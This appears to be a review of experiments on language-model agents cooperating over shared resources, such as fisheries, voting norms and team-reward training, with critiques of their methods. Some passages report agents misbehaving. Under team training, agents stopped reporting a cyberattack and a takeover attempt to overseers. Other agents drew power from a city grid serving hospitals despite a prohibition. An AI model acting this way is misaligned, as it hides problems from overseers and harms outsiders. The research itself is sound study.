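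| Model | Threshold test | Survival, without → with (months) | Catch per agent, without → with (tons) | Progress from selfish to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1% | 1.0 → 1.0 | 20.0 → 20.0 | 0% → 0% |
| Claude-3 Haiku | 9% | 1.0 → 12.0 | 20.0 → 108.9 | 0% → 81% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 1.4 → 8.0 | 20.8 → 41.9 | 1% → 20% |
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | 1.0 → 12.0 | 20.0 → 78.7 | 0% → 53% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 12.0 → 12.0 | 71.4 → 117.2 | 47% → 88% |

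Piatti and colleagues compared each model's results with its own results under the original prompt, and measured efficiency against a sustainable catch of 600 tons. The last column can show differences between models with the same survival time. With the added sentence in the prompt, Claude-3 Haiku and Llama-3-70B both kept the lake from collapsing all year in every run, but Llama-3-70B made only about half of the possible improvement.

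### Morality or arithmetic

The sentence also gives agents the sustainability threshold. According to the paper's formula, the stated amount is the threshold for the whole group, 50 tons for a full lake. The printed prompts for the pasture and pollution scenarios instead give 10 units per agent, so the stated amount was probably each agent's equal share of the threshold. With that figure, agents would not have to calculate the threshold or agree on how to divide it.

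GPT-4o's result in the fishery fits this objection well. Without the sentence, its groups kept the lake full but caught far less than they could have. In one published conversation, an agent worried that a total catch of 49 tons was "cutting it close", and another proposed a limit of 40. With the sentence, GPT-4o agents caught 64% more. A reliable figure for the safe limit would explain this increase much better than a reminder to consider other people.

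Claude-3 Haiku could rarely calculate the threshold itself, so the sentence gave it a number it lacked. The objection is harder to apply to Llama-3-70B, which answered every threshold question about the fishery correctly. Without the sentence, its groups still emptied the lake in the first month of every run. It could do the arithmetic but apparently did not use it when deciding how much to catch. The sentence may have prompted it to take the next month into account, though a reminder with no moral content might have worked as well.

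Even after reading the sentence, Llama-3-70B groups in the pasture scenario destroyed the resource in the first month, although the model scored 97% on the threshold test for that scenario.

An evaluator could separate the two explanations with four prompts:

- The original prompt plus a neutral sentence of similar length.
- The number alone, such as a statement that the lake will shrink if the total catch exceeds 50 tons.
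- The moral question alone, asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way.
- The number and the moral question together.

A fifth prompt could give a figure that is safe but too low, such as 8 tons per agent. Agents that caught exactly 8 tons would be following the number rather than reasoning about the lake. The 2024 experiment used none of these prompts. The prompt in *Theory of Scene*, which tells agents to work out the division themselves, also produced large gains, so some models may not need a ready-made answer.

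### The 2025 reproduction

Curvo and colleagues repeated the universalization experiment in the fishery, with three runs of each setup. Their results largely agree with the earlier ones. Runs with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 lasted 12 months with or without the universalization sentence. With the sentence added, survival time rose from 2 months to 12 for Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, from 1 to 12 for GPT-3.5, and from 1 to 6.7 for Mistral-7B. Runs with the two Llama-2 models collapsed in the first month either way.

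GPT-4o-mini, which was not in the original experiment, showed the largest change. Its groups had emptied the lake in the first month, but now every agent caught exactly 120 tons over the year in all three runs, the total from taking 10 tons each month. GPT-4o's groups again lasted all year under both prompts, and their catch rose from 71 to 116 tons per agent. Both results are consistent with agents taking the amount the sentence implied.

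Some models did better than in the original 2024 experiment. GPT-3.5 survived in all three runs, compared with three of five originally. A model with a true survival rate of 60% would survive all three runs about 22% of the time, so this difference is not evidence of a real change.

In their reproduction, Curvo and colleagues confirmed that the sentence works in the fishery, but they used the same wording and so did not test why it works. The 2024 paper reports results for universalization in all three scenarios, but Curvo and colleagues chose the fishery partly because they believed the original researchers had examined it only there. Universalization helped less in the two scenarios they left out.

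Some of the reproduction's other figures may also be unreliable. The paper reports an average catch of 32.7 tons per agent for Llama-2-13B groups that lasted one month, but five agents cannot average more than 20 tons from a lake that holds 100. According to the text, Qwen2.5-0.5B lasted half the year with the sentence and Qwen2.5-7B did not improve. The table lists 2.3 months for the smaller model and 7.7 for the larger one, so the text may have swapped the two models.

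### A greedy newcomer

A rule that works among the agents who established it may fail when a newcomer does not share it. Piatti and colleagues tested this by adding a selfish newcomer to established groups of four GPT-4o agents. The newcomer was told to make money, to take risks and break rules if necessary, and not to care whether any fish remained. It had not seen the group's history. Overall, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3% and equality fell from 0.94 to 0.72. The table breaks down these changes by scenario.

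| Scenario | Runs that lasted, ordinary → newcomer | Survival (months) | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 0.98 → 0.86 |
| Pasture | 1 of 5 → 0 of 5 | 6.6 → 4.4 | 0.95 → 0.87 |
| Pollution | 2 of 5 → 0 of 5 | 9.2 → 3.4 | 0.91 → 0.43 |

The fishery is the best test of an established rule because it was the only scenario in which ordinary GPT-4o groups reliably sustained the resource. The newcomer did not deplete the lake in any run. In one example, it took a large catch in its first month, and the original agents then persuaded it to take less. The other two scenarios provide little evidence about how robust norms are, since most groups in them collapsed without a newcomer.

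The ordinary groups are an imperfect baseline because the experiment changed more than one thing. The four original agents also received a new instruction saying that they cared about their village and its people. The fifth agent missed the first three months, which can lower equality even if no agent is greedy. For example, if every agent takes 10 units a month and the run ends after month five, the four original agents have 50 units each and the fifth has 20, so equality is 0.89. A better control would add a fifth agent with ordinary instructions at the same time.

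The reported fall in average catch, from 66 to 35 units, is less reliable than it appears. In the pasture and pollution scenarios, every group with a newcomer exhausted its stock. That requires a total catch of at least 95 units, or 19 per agent, but the reported averages are about 12, so the calculation must have left something out, perhaps the catches from before the newcomer arrived. In the fishery, the paper compares the newcomer groups' 81 tons per agent with 108.8 tons, which matches GPT-4-turbo's result. GPT-4o's own figure was 71.4 tons, and compared with that, the average catch rose.

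An evaluator could compute the longest survival time possible given the newcomer's actual catches and compare the group's survival time with it. This would show how much the original agents could have done. If the newcomer takes 30 tons every month, the other four can keep the lake full by taking 5 tons each. If it takes 60 tons from a full lake, the lake will hold only 80 tons the next month even if the others take nothing.

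Partners can also overfish without being told to be greedy. Curvo and colleagues mixed GPT-4o-mini, which usually takes 20 tons in the first month, with more restrained models. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it cut its catch after the others raised the subject, and all of these groups lasted the year. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, only one of three groups lasted the year. The two GPT-4o-mini agents again reduced their catches after talking, but the lake had already lost more fish. If the DeepSeek-V3 agents took 10 tons each, the lake would start the second month with 80 tons if there were one overfisher and 60 if there were two.

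Discussion did not always save the group. With four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini, groups lasted an average of 3.7 months.

### Norms formed by voting and imitation

In October 2025, Gupta and colleagues studied groups that had to develop their own rules. Ten agents shared a lake, and the prompts did not tell them how effort affected the catch or how fast the fish reproduced. Each round had four steps:

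1. Each agent chose a fishing effort between 0 and 1. Its catch was proportional to its effort and to the number of fish in the lake.
2. It could punish another villager by reducing that villager's savings.
3. It saw the others' efforts and total payoffs, and rewrote its personal strategy in a sentence.
4. It proposed a policy for the village, and the agents voted. The winning text went into everyone's prompt for the next round.

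Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B. Each agent started with a short statement favoring either altruistic behavior, such as sharing the lake fairly, or selfish behavior, such as competing to catch more than others. Populations were all altruistic, all selfish or evenly split. The fish reproduced slowly in one lake and quickly in the other.

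The choice of model affected survival time more than the starting statements did. In the fast-growing lake, the model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time and the share of altruists for 2%. In the slow-growing lake, these figures were 6% and 2%, and the combination of model and starting statements accounted for a further 11%. Altruistic statements helped the three larger models last longer there, but did not save the smaller ones. Results from testing a moral instruction on one model may therefore not apply to another.

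### Separating the vote from imitation

To find out which part of the system sustained cooperation, the researchers removed the vote, the information that allowed imitation, or both. They ran these tests with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B.

| What agents could use | Mean survival (rounds, maximum 50) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Imitation only | 17.6 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

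The last figure, about 23 rounds for groups with both channels, is inferred from the paper's overall mean of 20.98. It assumes equal numbers of runs in all four conditions, as the reported degrees of freedom suggest. If the estimate is right, voting helped, while imitation alone added little and may have weakened the effect of voting. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents sometimes copied neighbours who were doing well in the short term by overfishing.

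Vote-only groups with selfish starting statements lasted 38.2 rounds on average, which implies about 21.5 for the other vote-only groups. The paper cites this as evidence that voting alone can beat the full system, but its significance test does not test that claim. It compares the selfish vote-only groups with the average for all vote-only groups, which includes them, and not with the full system. The overall comparison also includes groups without either channel in the average they are compared with, which makes the difference look smaller than it was.

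The benefit of voting also depended on the model. GPT-4o groups with only a vote lasted 16.7 rounds on average, about as long as typical groups with neither channel. Groups of the other two models with only a vote averaged 32.3 rounds.

The policies help explain these differences. In one pair of runs in the fast-growing lake, both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o agents began by endorsing maximum effort, mistakenly believing it was sustainable. By round 10, the DeepSeek-R1 policy called for an effort of 0.6, while the GPT-4o policy still allowed 0.9 and reached 0.6 only by round 30. From about round 40, the DeepSeek-R1 agents allowed slightly more fishing and asked richer villagers to support poorer ones.

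A widely shared norm can still fail. The researchers measured how similar agents' norms were to one another and to the group's average norm. GPT-4o-mini scored very high on both measures, but it was among the smaller models that collapsed early in the slow-growing lake.

### How close the groups came to the best harvest

Gupta and colleagues plot their efficiency scores, which compare each catch with the optimal sustainable harvest, over time rather than reporting averages, so the results show a pattern but don't allow a precise ranking. In the slow-growing lake, groups typically caught more than the optimum early on and then ran out of fish. In the fast-growing lake, DeepSeek-R1 groups stabilised after 15 to 20 rounds and then slowly increased their catch, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 groups settled at lower levels.

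The other baselines in the study were rule-based agents and groups without voting or imitation. Fully calculating the best possible outcome would also show whether every agent could have survived. Under the published parameters, the lake can hold 300 fish. With slow growth, a group that starts with a full lake can catch at most 300 + 49 × 15, or 1,035 fish, in 50 rounds. That is about 2.1 fish per agent per round, compared with 5.0 in the fast-growing lake.

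The published parameter list does not include how much each agent eats. If the amount is more than 2.1 fish and agents start with no savings, no norm could keep all ten alive for 50 rounds in the slow-growing lake. Since a run ends at the first death, the short survival times in that lake would then partly reflect an impossible task. An evaluator should calculate the longest possible survival time for each lake before blaming the agents or their rules.

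### Training a model with moral rewards

Instructions in a prompt can be lost when the next user replaces it, whereas training changes the model itself. When Piche and colleagues trained language models on their own game payoffs, the models became greedier. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), by Tennant and colleagues, instead applies the group's earlier work on moral rewards to a language model. They trained the model in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on duty or on the players' combined payoff, and some of the strategies it learned carried over to other two-player games.

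Such a result could mean that the model learned a principle or a habit of picking the cooperative option. In most social dilemmas, the two lead to the same choice. An evaluator can tell them apart with a game in which they conflict. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both choose "cooperate", 4 each if both choose "defect" and 1 each if they choose differently. Against a partner that always defects, a model that maximizes the combined payoff would also defect, for a total of 8 instead of 2. A model that habitually chooses "cooperate" would make both players worse off. Renaming the options between games would be a further check.

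Evaluators should compare the morally trained model with both the untrained model and a copy trained for the same number of steps on ordinary game payoffs. In a small matrix game, they can read the best joint payoff from the payoff table. Reporting how much of that payoff each pair obtained would show whether moral training helped the pair or only increased the number of choices labelled cooperative.

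### Training on the group's reward

Researchers can also reward a whole team for its joint results and see whether the agents become more cooperative in general. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model this way in *Avalon-M1*. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, all running on the same model. They divide work, share files and post on a message board. Training reinforces every agent's actions according to the team's total reward, without estimating what each agent contributed.

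Training covered 147 environments. On 16 benchmarks outside the training set, the teams' average score rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after 200 steps. The researchers also tested versions of the model from different stages of training in collective-action games. Cooperation stayed high when rules enforced it or when it was rewarded within the episode, but declined when it depended on trust or brought no reward within the episode. In a public goods game, cooperation peaked at step 100, fell, and then partly recovered.

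The clearest decline came in a stag hunt with eight agents. The hunt succeeded only if at least six chose "stag", while anyone who chose "hare" always received 4 tokens. In an example from step 180, four agents chose stag in the first round, so the hunt failed. Before the second round, agents said they would choose hare because they could not count on enough others, and they did not describe this as putting themselves first.

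Their caution made sense if they expected the same behaviour again. An agent that chooses stag needs at least five of the other seven to join it. If each joins independently with 90% probability, the hunt succeeds 97% of the time. At 75%, it succeeds 76% of the time, and at 50%, 23% of the time. Moderate doubts about the others can therefore make stag a bad choice even for an agent that cares about the group.

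The cooperation rate is a poor guide to the group's outcome in this game. If a failed stag hunt pays nothing, four stag hunters and four hare hunters earn 16 tokens in total, while eight hare hunters earn 32. A group with a 50% cooperation rate would therefore do worse than one in which nobody cooperated. Evaluators should report the group's total alongside the 32 tokens earned when all eight agents hunt hare and the total earned when all eight successfully hunt stag.

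In a test of self-sacrifice, a stranded crew had a limited supply of breathing gas, and some members had to leave so that the others could survive until rescue. At step 200, two runs ended in catastrophe, the first fatal outcomes in this test. Both crews had drawn lots, but the result was not binding. The agents whose names were drawn said they would leave if the group wanted them to, but the group let them decide, and nobody left. One of these agents later decided to stay because leaving meant almost certain death.

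The crews had a procedure for choosing who should go but no way to enforce it. Here the cooperative baseline is the largest number of members who could survive with perfect coordination. Comparing the number of survivors in each run with that baseline would distinguish deaths that the shortage made unavoidable from deaths caused by indecision.

### Cooperation with people outside the team

Agents that share a reward may work well together without becoming more cooperative towards outsiders. Zarov and colleagues also tested whether agents would join in harmful acts and whether they would report problems to people outside the group. They ran each scenario 30 times at each training stage they tested.

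No agents took control from a human committee or joined a cyberattack, and at least 99% of those playing engineers refused to sign a false safety report. They were less consistent about reporting problems. In the takeover scenario, every group raised a concern with an independent inspector at step 50, but from step 100 no more than 7% of groups contacted either the inspector or the committee. In the cyberattack scenario, the share of groups that alerted the evaluation team fell from 77% at step 50 to zero from step 186. The share of engineers who reported the false safety document fell from 68% to a low of 36%, returned to 68% by step 190, and was 53% at step 200.

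Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting may have declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the team. They acknowledge that their experiments do not isolate the cause. They compared the model with itself at earlier stages of training, and did not train a separate copy on the same tasks with rewards for individual work. Without that control, it is unclear whether sharing a reward caused these changes or whether long training on any demanding tasks would have produced them. The results do show that cooperation in other situations did not rise steadily as teamwork on the training tasks improved.

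## When cooperation keeps a group alive and when it does not

In many fishery experiments, groups that limited their catch also lasted longer, but this does not show that cooperation caused their survival. Groups can die out despite cooperating or survive without it. In the 2017 apple commons, for example, sustainability recovered as peace fell, because agents in time-out could not pick apples. To find out whether cooperation keeps a group alive, evaluators need to record both cooperation and survival in every run and then change one possible cause at a time.

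### Testing whether cooperation causes survival

A useful first step is to plot each run as a point, with how much the group cooperated on one axis and how many members were alive at the end on the other. Averages across runs can hide the relationship between the two. If a population cooperates in half its runs and survives in half its runs, it could have survived in the runs where it cooperated or in the runs where it didn't.

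Even a clear pattern in the graph does not show that cooperation caused survival. Suppose ten groups on a rich lake cooperate in 80% of their choices and all survive, while ten groups on a poor lake cooperate in 40% and all collapse. The richer lake could have produced both cooperation and survival. Groups on the same lake all cooperated at the same rate, so the data can't show whether more cooperation would have helped.

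The evaluator could run an experiment that imposes a catch limit on half the groups and leaves the lake, the model and the prompt unchanged. Running both halves from the same random seeds gives matched pairs, which reduces the effect of luck.

The evaluator should also check that the resource can feed everyone, since otherwise even perfect cooperation cannot prevent deaths.

The table lists five reasons why cooperation and survival can part, with a change to the experiment that would test each one.

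| Reason | What a run looks like | Change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The resource cannot feed everyone | Members share fairly, then starve or exhaust the stock | Add food |
| Partners exploit the cooperators | Cooperators die sooner than defectors | Replace the defectors with cooperators |
| Members hold back but neglect necessary work | Members starve although the stock is healthy | Require a minimum catch or amount of work |
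| The group expels members | The run lasts, with fewer members | Forbid expulsion |
| The group harms outsiders | Members live and outsiders bear the cost | Remove the harmful option |

### When defection shrinks the population

In most of the games so far, the number of players is fixed or can only fall. In *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics* (2006), Christoph Hauert, Miranda Holmes and Michael Doebeli analysed a public goods game in which the population can also grow. Players who earn more reproduce faster if there is empty space for their offspring. This is an ecological public goods game because the players' choices change the number of players.

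The players meet in randomly formed groups, which get smaller as the population shrinks. Contributing is more attractive in a smaller group because each contributor gets back a larger share of what it put in. For example, if the game triples a contribution of 1 unit and divides the result equally among the group, the contributor gets back 3 units divided by the group size.

| Group size | Contributor's share of its own contribution | Net effect on the contributor |
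|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | +0.5 |

An agent gains by contributing whenever the multiplier is larger than the group size. A defector still earns more than a contributor in the same group, because it shares the pot without contributing to it. But across many random groups of two, contributors earn more on average, because each gains from its own contribution.

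A population can recover from the spread of defectors if its groups shrink as it declines. In a dense population, groups are large and defectors spread, so average payoffs fall and deaths outnumber births. As the population shrinks, groups become small enough for cooperators to spread. Their contributions raise payoffs, and the population grows until defectors have the advantage again. Cooperators and defectors can therefore coexist.

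Smaller groups do not always rescue a population. In a prisoner's dilemma between pairs, groups cannot get any smaller, so defection keeps its advantage and the population dies out.

A low cooperation rate can come just before a recovery or just before extinction, and a researcher who measured cooperation only once could not tell which. Tracking population size as well would help. In most experiments with language-model agents, agents that die are not replaced, so a group cannot recover its numbers. Each death still reduces the amount of food the group needs, even if the survivors don't cooperate more.

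### A lake that cannot feed everyone

Rehm tested how much cooperation can achieve at three levels of scarcity. In this version of the GovSim fishery, published in September 2026, five copies of a language model each need 7 units a round, so the group needs 420 units over 12 rounds. The third column below gives the group's total catch if it takes half the lake's capacity every round.

| Version | Lake capacity | Total over 12 rounds | Compared with the 420 needed |
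|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 100 throughout | 600 | 180 to spare |
| No slack | Falls from 100 to 65 | 420 | Exactly enough |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls from 100 to 56 | About 380 | 40 short |

In the version with no slack, the group has to catch more than it needs in the first rounds and save the surplus, because the lake later yields only 32.5 units a round. Under fatal scarcity, the lake later yields 28 units a round, which is enough for only four agents.

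Agents in all the groups could talk, but only half the groups could make laws. In those groups, the agents discussed what to do after each round of fishing, and any of them could write a law as a short computer program. Laws could limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or remove a member. A checker tried each program on a copy of the lake and returned faulty ones for repair. The agents then voted, and any law that won a majority applied in every later round.

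Rehm ran eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Each model ran with five matched seeds, giving 40 runs per condition. Both survival measures require the run to last all 12 rounds. The stricter one also requires that no agent has starved, but it allows expulsions. The other requires only that at least one agent is still active.

| Version | Lasted and nobody starved, without laws → with laws | Lasted with at least one agent, without laws → with laws |
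|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 52.5% → 75.0% | 72.5% → 85.0% |
| No slack | 5.0% → 5.0% | 20.0% → 22.5% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0.0% → 2.5% | 20.0% → 25.0% |

Laws seemed to help only when there was plenty of fish. In 12 of the matched pairs with plentiful fish, only the group with laws avoided starvation, and in three, only the group without laws did. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 3.5% of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21%, so the evidence that laws helped is only suggestive.

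The effect of laws also varied by model. Without laws, groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 overfished in every round and lasted 2.6 rounds on average, but with laws they avoided starvation in four of five runs. Groups of Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws.

The same behaviour can save one group and ruin another, as it did with GPT-5.4 Mini. Judging from the published efficiency scores, its groups without laws caught about 35 units a round, the amount five agents need, both under plenty and in the version with no slack. All five agents survived every run under plenty, but every run with no slack ended after eight rounds.

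These groups collapsed because they took too little at the start, not because they were greedy. They divided their catch almost equally and took no more than they needed. In the first round, they could have caught 50 units and saved 15, but they left fish in a lake that was already close to full and could not store them. A measure that rewards small catches would have given this behaviour a good score.

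Overuse is also hard to measure. GovSim's individual over-usage measure flagged at most 1.08% of catches, even though many lakes collapsed. Rehm therefore counted the rounds in which the whole group took more than half the lake's capacity. This detects far more overfishing but can still miss the decline of a lake that is already low. If the lake can hold 100 units but contains only 50, a group that takes 40 stays under the limit but leaves 10, which grow to only 20 by the next round.

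### Survival by expulsion or by sharing

Rehm then made three separate changes to the version with fatal scarcity. In one, the models could reason at length before proposing laws and voting. In another, the group started with a treasury of 100 units, which agents could distribute only by passing a law. In the third, one agent could enact laws without a vote. The last column shows the number of agents still active at the end of each run, summed over all 40 runs, out of a possible 200.

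| Groups with laws, under fatal scarcity | Lasted and nobody starved | Lasted with at least one agent | Agents left in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other change | 2.5% | 25.0% | 18 |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | 37.5% | 33 |
| Treasury of 100 units | 27.5% | 32.5% | 56 |
| One agent decides | 15.0% | 27.5% | 19 |

Extended reasoning and the treasury each produced 11 runs without starvation, a rate of 27.5%. All 11 groups with extended reasoning had removed members, whereas ten of the 11 with the treasury kept all five members by sharing, and only one removed anybody. An evaluator who looked only at the rate would miss this difference.

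The treasury also makes it possible to test whether scarcity explains the deaths. It holds more than twice the 40 units that a careful group would otherwise lack, so survival no longer requires a sacrifice. A larger share of groups survived without starvation, but 29 of 40 still failed, and all the successes came from three of the eight models. Scarcity was therefore one cause of failure, but most groups also could not manage the food they had.

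Without extended reasoning or a treasury, agents often proposed removing members but rarely agreed to it. Across all three versions of the lake, laws whose preview named someone to be removed made up 17% of proposals, and only 1.6% of those laws passed. Under fatal scarcity, removing one agent is enough, but 91 of the 118 removal laws proposed would have removed at least two, and only one of the 91 passed.

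The way a ballot presented a law had a large effect on how agents voted. Rehm tested one removal law, varying only its timing and what the preview showed voters. Only 8% of votes were in favour when the preview named the agent that would leave at once, compared with 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. Many voters understood the delayed law, since two-thirds mentioned the removal in their explanations. Under fatal scarcity, a single sentence about duty to the community led agents to accept their own removal 91% of the time, compared with 2.5% after a sentence about self-interest. A group's survival can therefore depend on the wording of a ballot as well as on how cooperative its members are.

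All seven groups that first removed a member in the opening three rounds lasted without starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until round 6 or later. Rehm cautions that groups able to act early may have been healthier anyway. Randomly assigning the round of the first removal would settle whether early removal itself improves survival.

Letting one agent decide did not solve the problem, even though every removal law it proposed took effect. Agents ruling alone enacted only 3.3 laws per run, compared with 10.6 for groups with extended reasoning, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of voting.

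### Survival at outsiders' expense

A group can also keep every member alive by harming people outside it. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) studies four copies of a language model that can draw power from a shared battery or harm people by drawing it from a city grid. Each agent loses one unit of power a turn and shuts down permanently when it runs out. In the scarce version, each agent starts with 10 units and the battery holds another 10. An agent can take up to 5 units a turn from the battery or 10 from the grid. The agents are told in the prompt that the grid powers hospitals and homes and that they must not use it.

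A run lasts 13 turns, so at one unit per turn each agent would use 13 units. The four agents together would need 52, but the group has only 50. The paper instead puts each agent's need at 12.5 units, which would let all four survive by drawing 2.5 each from the battery. Everyone can survive without the grid only if the program checks who is alive before it subtracts the last turn's unit.

The researchers ran each of 11 models ten times. The table shows seven of them in the scarce version.

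| Model | Uses of the grid per run | Agents that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.9 | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.4 | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 21.0 | 97.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 31.3 | 100% |
| o4-mini | 34.2 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.0 | 100% |

Models that used the grid most also survived most. The paper's text says the exploitative models failed to survive, but its table shows the opposite.

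The more ethical groups lost agents because they divided power unevenly, even though they acquired enough of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's groups acquired about 11 units per run, which was enough for all four agents, according to the paper. The grid supplied only one of those units, so the agents must have emptied the battery. If two agents draw 5 units each, for example, they survive and the other two shut down. That would give a survival rate of 50%, close to what the researchers found. These groups refrained from harming outsiders, but agents almost never gave each other power.

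The agents did not need most of their grid use to survive, either. Each agent lacks 2.5 units and gets 10 from one use, so four uses would save the whole group even without the battery, but Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36 uses. In another version, each agent started with 30 units, far more than it needed, and Gemini 2.0 Flash still used the grid 24.7 times per run.

Mohammadi and Yavari also tried to reduce the harm. After an agent used the grid, they added a message to its prompt saying that it felt guilty and wanted to make amends, and they kept a log of past guilt in its memory. They also added messages describing satisfaction after an agent shared power or joined others at the discussion table. With these messages, Qwen 2.5 72B used the grid 3.9 times instead of 31.3 in the scarce version, and 97.5% of its agents survived. Describing the same feelings in the original instructions reduced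 grid use only to 20.8.

The survival rate barely changed while the harm fell by almost 90%. An evaluator who reported only survival would have seen no benefit from the guilt messages and ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash among the best models. Counting survivors in runs with no grid use would better measure whether the group could survive by acceptable means.

### Cooperators with selfish partners

Cooperation can be fatal if a partner takes advantage of it. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested this with MoralSim, which puts ordinary social dilemmas into moral settings. Nine language models played a two-player prisoner's dilemma and a two-player public goods game. In the moral versions, cooperating meant reporting earnings honestly to a business partner, protecting users' privacy or making a product without harming the environment. In the main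 experiments, the opponent was a script that always cooperated or always defected.

In the privacy version, suppose two companies compete for 100 new users a month. If both respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one violates it, the violator gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both violate it, watchdogs intervene and each gets only 30. A company that needs 28 users a month to stay in business can therefore survive against a violator only by violating privacy too. But the two companies together get 100 users when only one violates privacy and 60 when both do, so the total can be higher when one company fails.

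In some runs, the researchers ended the game if the agent's payoff fell below a minimum. The survival rate is the share of rounds in which the agent earned at least that minimum, counting only rounds in which at least one available action would have left it with less. This differs from the share of agents that lasted to the end, because an agent that passes nine such rounds and fails the tenth scores 90% even though it is out of the game.

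The table gives results for six of the nine models, averaged over both kinds of opponent. Results in the moral column are also averaged over all three moral settings.

| Model | Cooperation, neutral → moral | Survival rate, neutral → moral |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% → 76.3% | 85.9% → 51.9% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% → 68.1% | 100% → 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% → 55.8% | 100% → 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% → 30.1% | 100% → 90.0% |
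| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% → 15.3% | 96.7% → 98.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% → 7.9% | 100% → 100% |

Moral framing increased cooperation in all nine models and lowered survival in seven. Survival rose slightly for DeepSeek-R1 and stayed the same for Qwen3-235B, the two models that cooperated least. In the moral settings, the correlation between cooperation and survival across the nine models was −0.97.

This is stronger evidence about cause than a correlation, because the researchers changed the moral setting and the scripted opponents could not respond. But it does not show that cooperation is bad for groups, since two cooperating agents could both do well. Half the opponents in the averages always defected, and the survival rate covers only one of the two players.

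Backmann and colleagues also found that all the models cooperated less when low payoffs could end the game. The threat of death can therefore reduce cooperation, which is another reason a graph of cooperation against survival cannot show which caused the other.

Conditional cooperation may offer some protection. In the moral settings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated more often than Llama 3.3 70B (55.8% against 48.7%) but also survived slightly more often (75.9% against 72.0%). Claude's choices matched its opponent's previous move more closely than any other model's did, especially when that opponent always defected. However, the difference in survival is small, and each setup had only five runs.

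*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang et al., 2025) simulated prehistoric hunter-gatherers with language-model agents that could choose whom to help. The agents gathered plants, hunted, shared food, robbed one another and had children. Each run began with two agents of each of four moral types, and children inherited their parents' type. Universal agents cared about everyone, and reciprocal agents cared about those who showed similar concern for others. Kin-focused agents cared about their families, and selfish agents cared only about themselves.

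The researchers ran the baseline eight times and three variations four times each, for 20 runs in all. The table gives the number of runs in which each type still had living members at step 80.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
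| Hidden moral types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents lasted in four of the 20 runs, compared with 12 for universal agents. But caring about more agents was not always the best strategy, since kin-focused agents survived most often in the baseline. They accepted help from universal agents while spending their own surplus on their children. When agents could not see one another's types, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and refused to help them. Universal agents avoided this mistake because they helped everybody.

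With so few runs, these explanations are tentative. Universal agents survived in all four runs with hidden types and in half of the baseline runs, but chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. According to the text, universal agents led when there was less time to talk, but in the table reciprocal agents are ahead.

Zhou and colleagues measured which types of agent lasted, which is different from whether the population survived. In the baseline, for example, selfish agents died out in most runs, but the population still grew from eight agents to an average of about 12.

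### Restraint without work

In Rehm's fishery, members of some groups starved although the lake stayed full. When fish were plentiful and agents could not make laws, groups of GPT-5.4 Mini and groups of Mistral Large 3 never exceeded the group's limit, and all their runs lasted 12 rounds. All five GPT-5.4 Mini agents survived every run, but an average of only 1.6 Mistral Large 3 agents did. Five agents need 70% of the largest sustainable catch, and the Mistral Large 3 groups caught only 59%. An average of 1.6 Mistral Large 3 agents also survived when they could make laws.

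Emergence World shows a similar problem on a larger scale. The company Emergence AI built it to see how groups of agents behave when they run continuously for days. NDTV reported that the company ran one 15-day simulation for each of four models and a fifth with a mixture of models. Each simulation had ten agents and more than 40 locations, including a library and a police station. The agents had to obey laws against theft, deception and destroying property.

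The crime and death counts below come from Emergence AI's own account, as quoted by IFLScience, except the figures for Claude, which come from press reports.

| Agents | Crimes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten survived |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All ten died |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The world ended after about four days |
| Mixed models | 352 | Seven agents died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Ran to the end |

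GPT-5 Mini's society had almost no crime, but its agents did not do what they needed to stay alive, and all ten died within a week. Gizmodo reported that they had made only two proposals for governing their society. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude's agents made 58. GPT-5 Mini's low crime count may therefore reflect inactivity more than cooperation.

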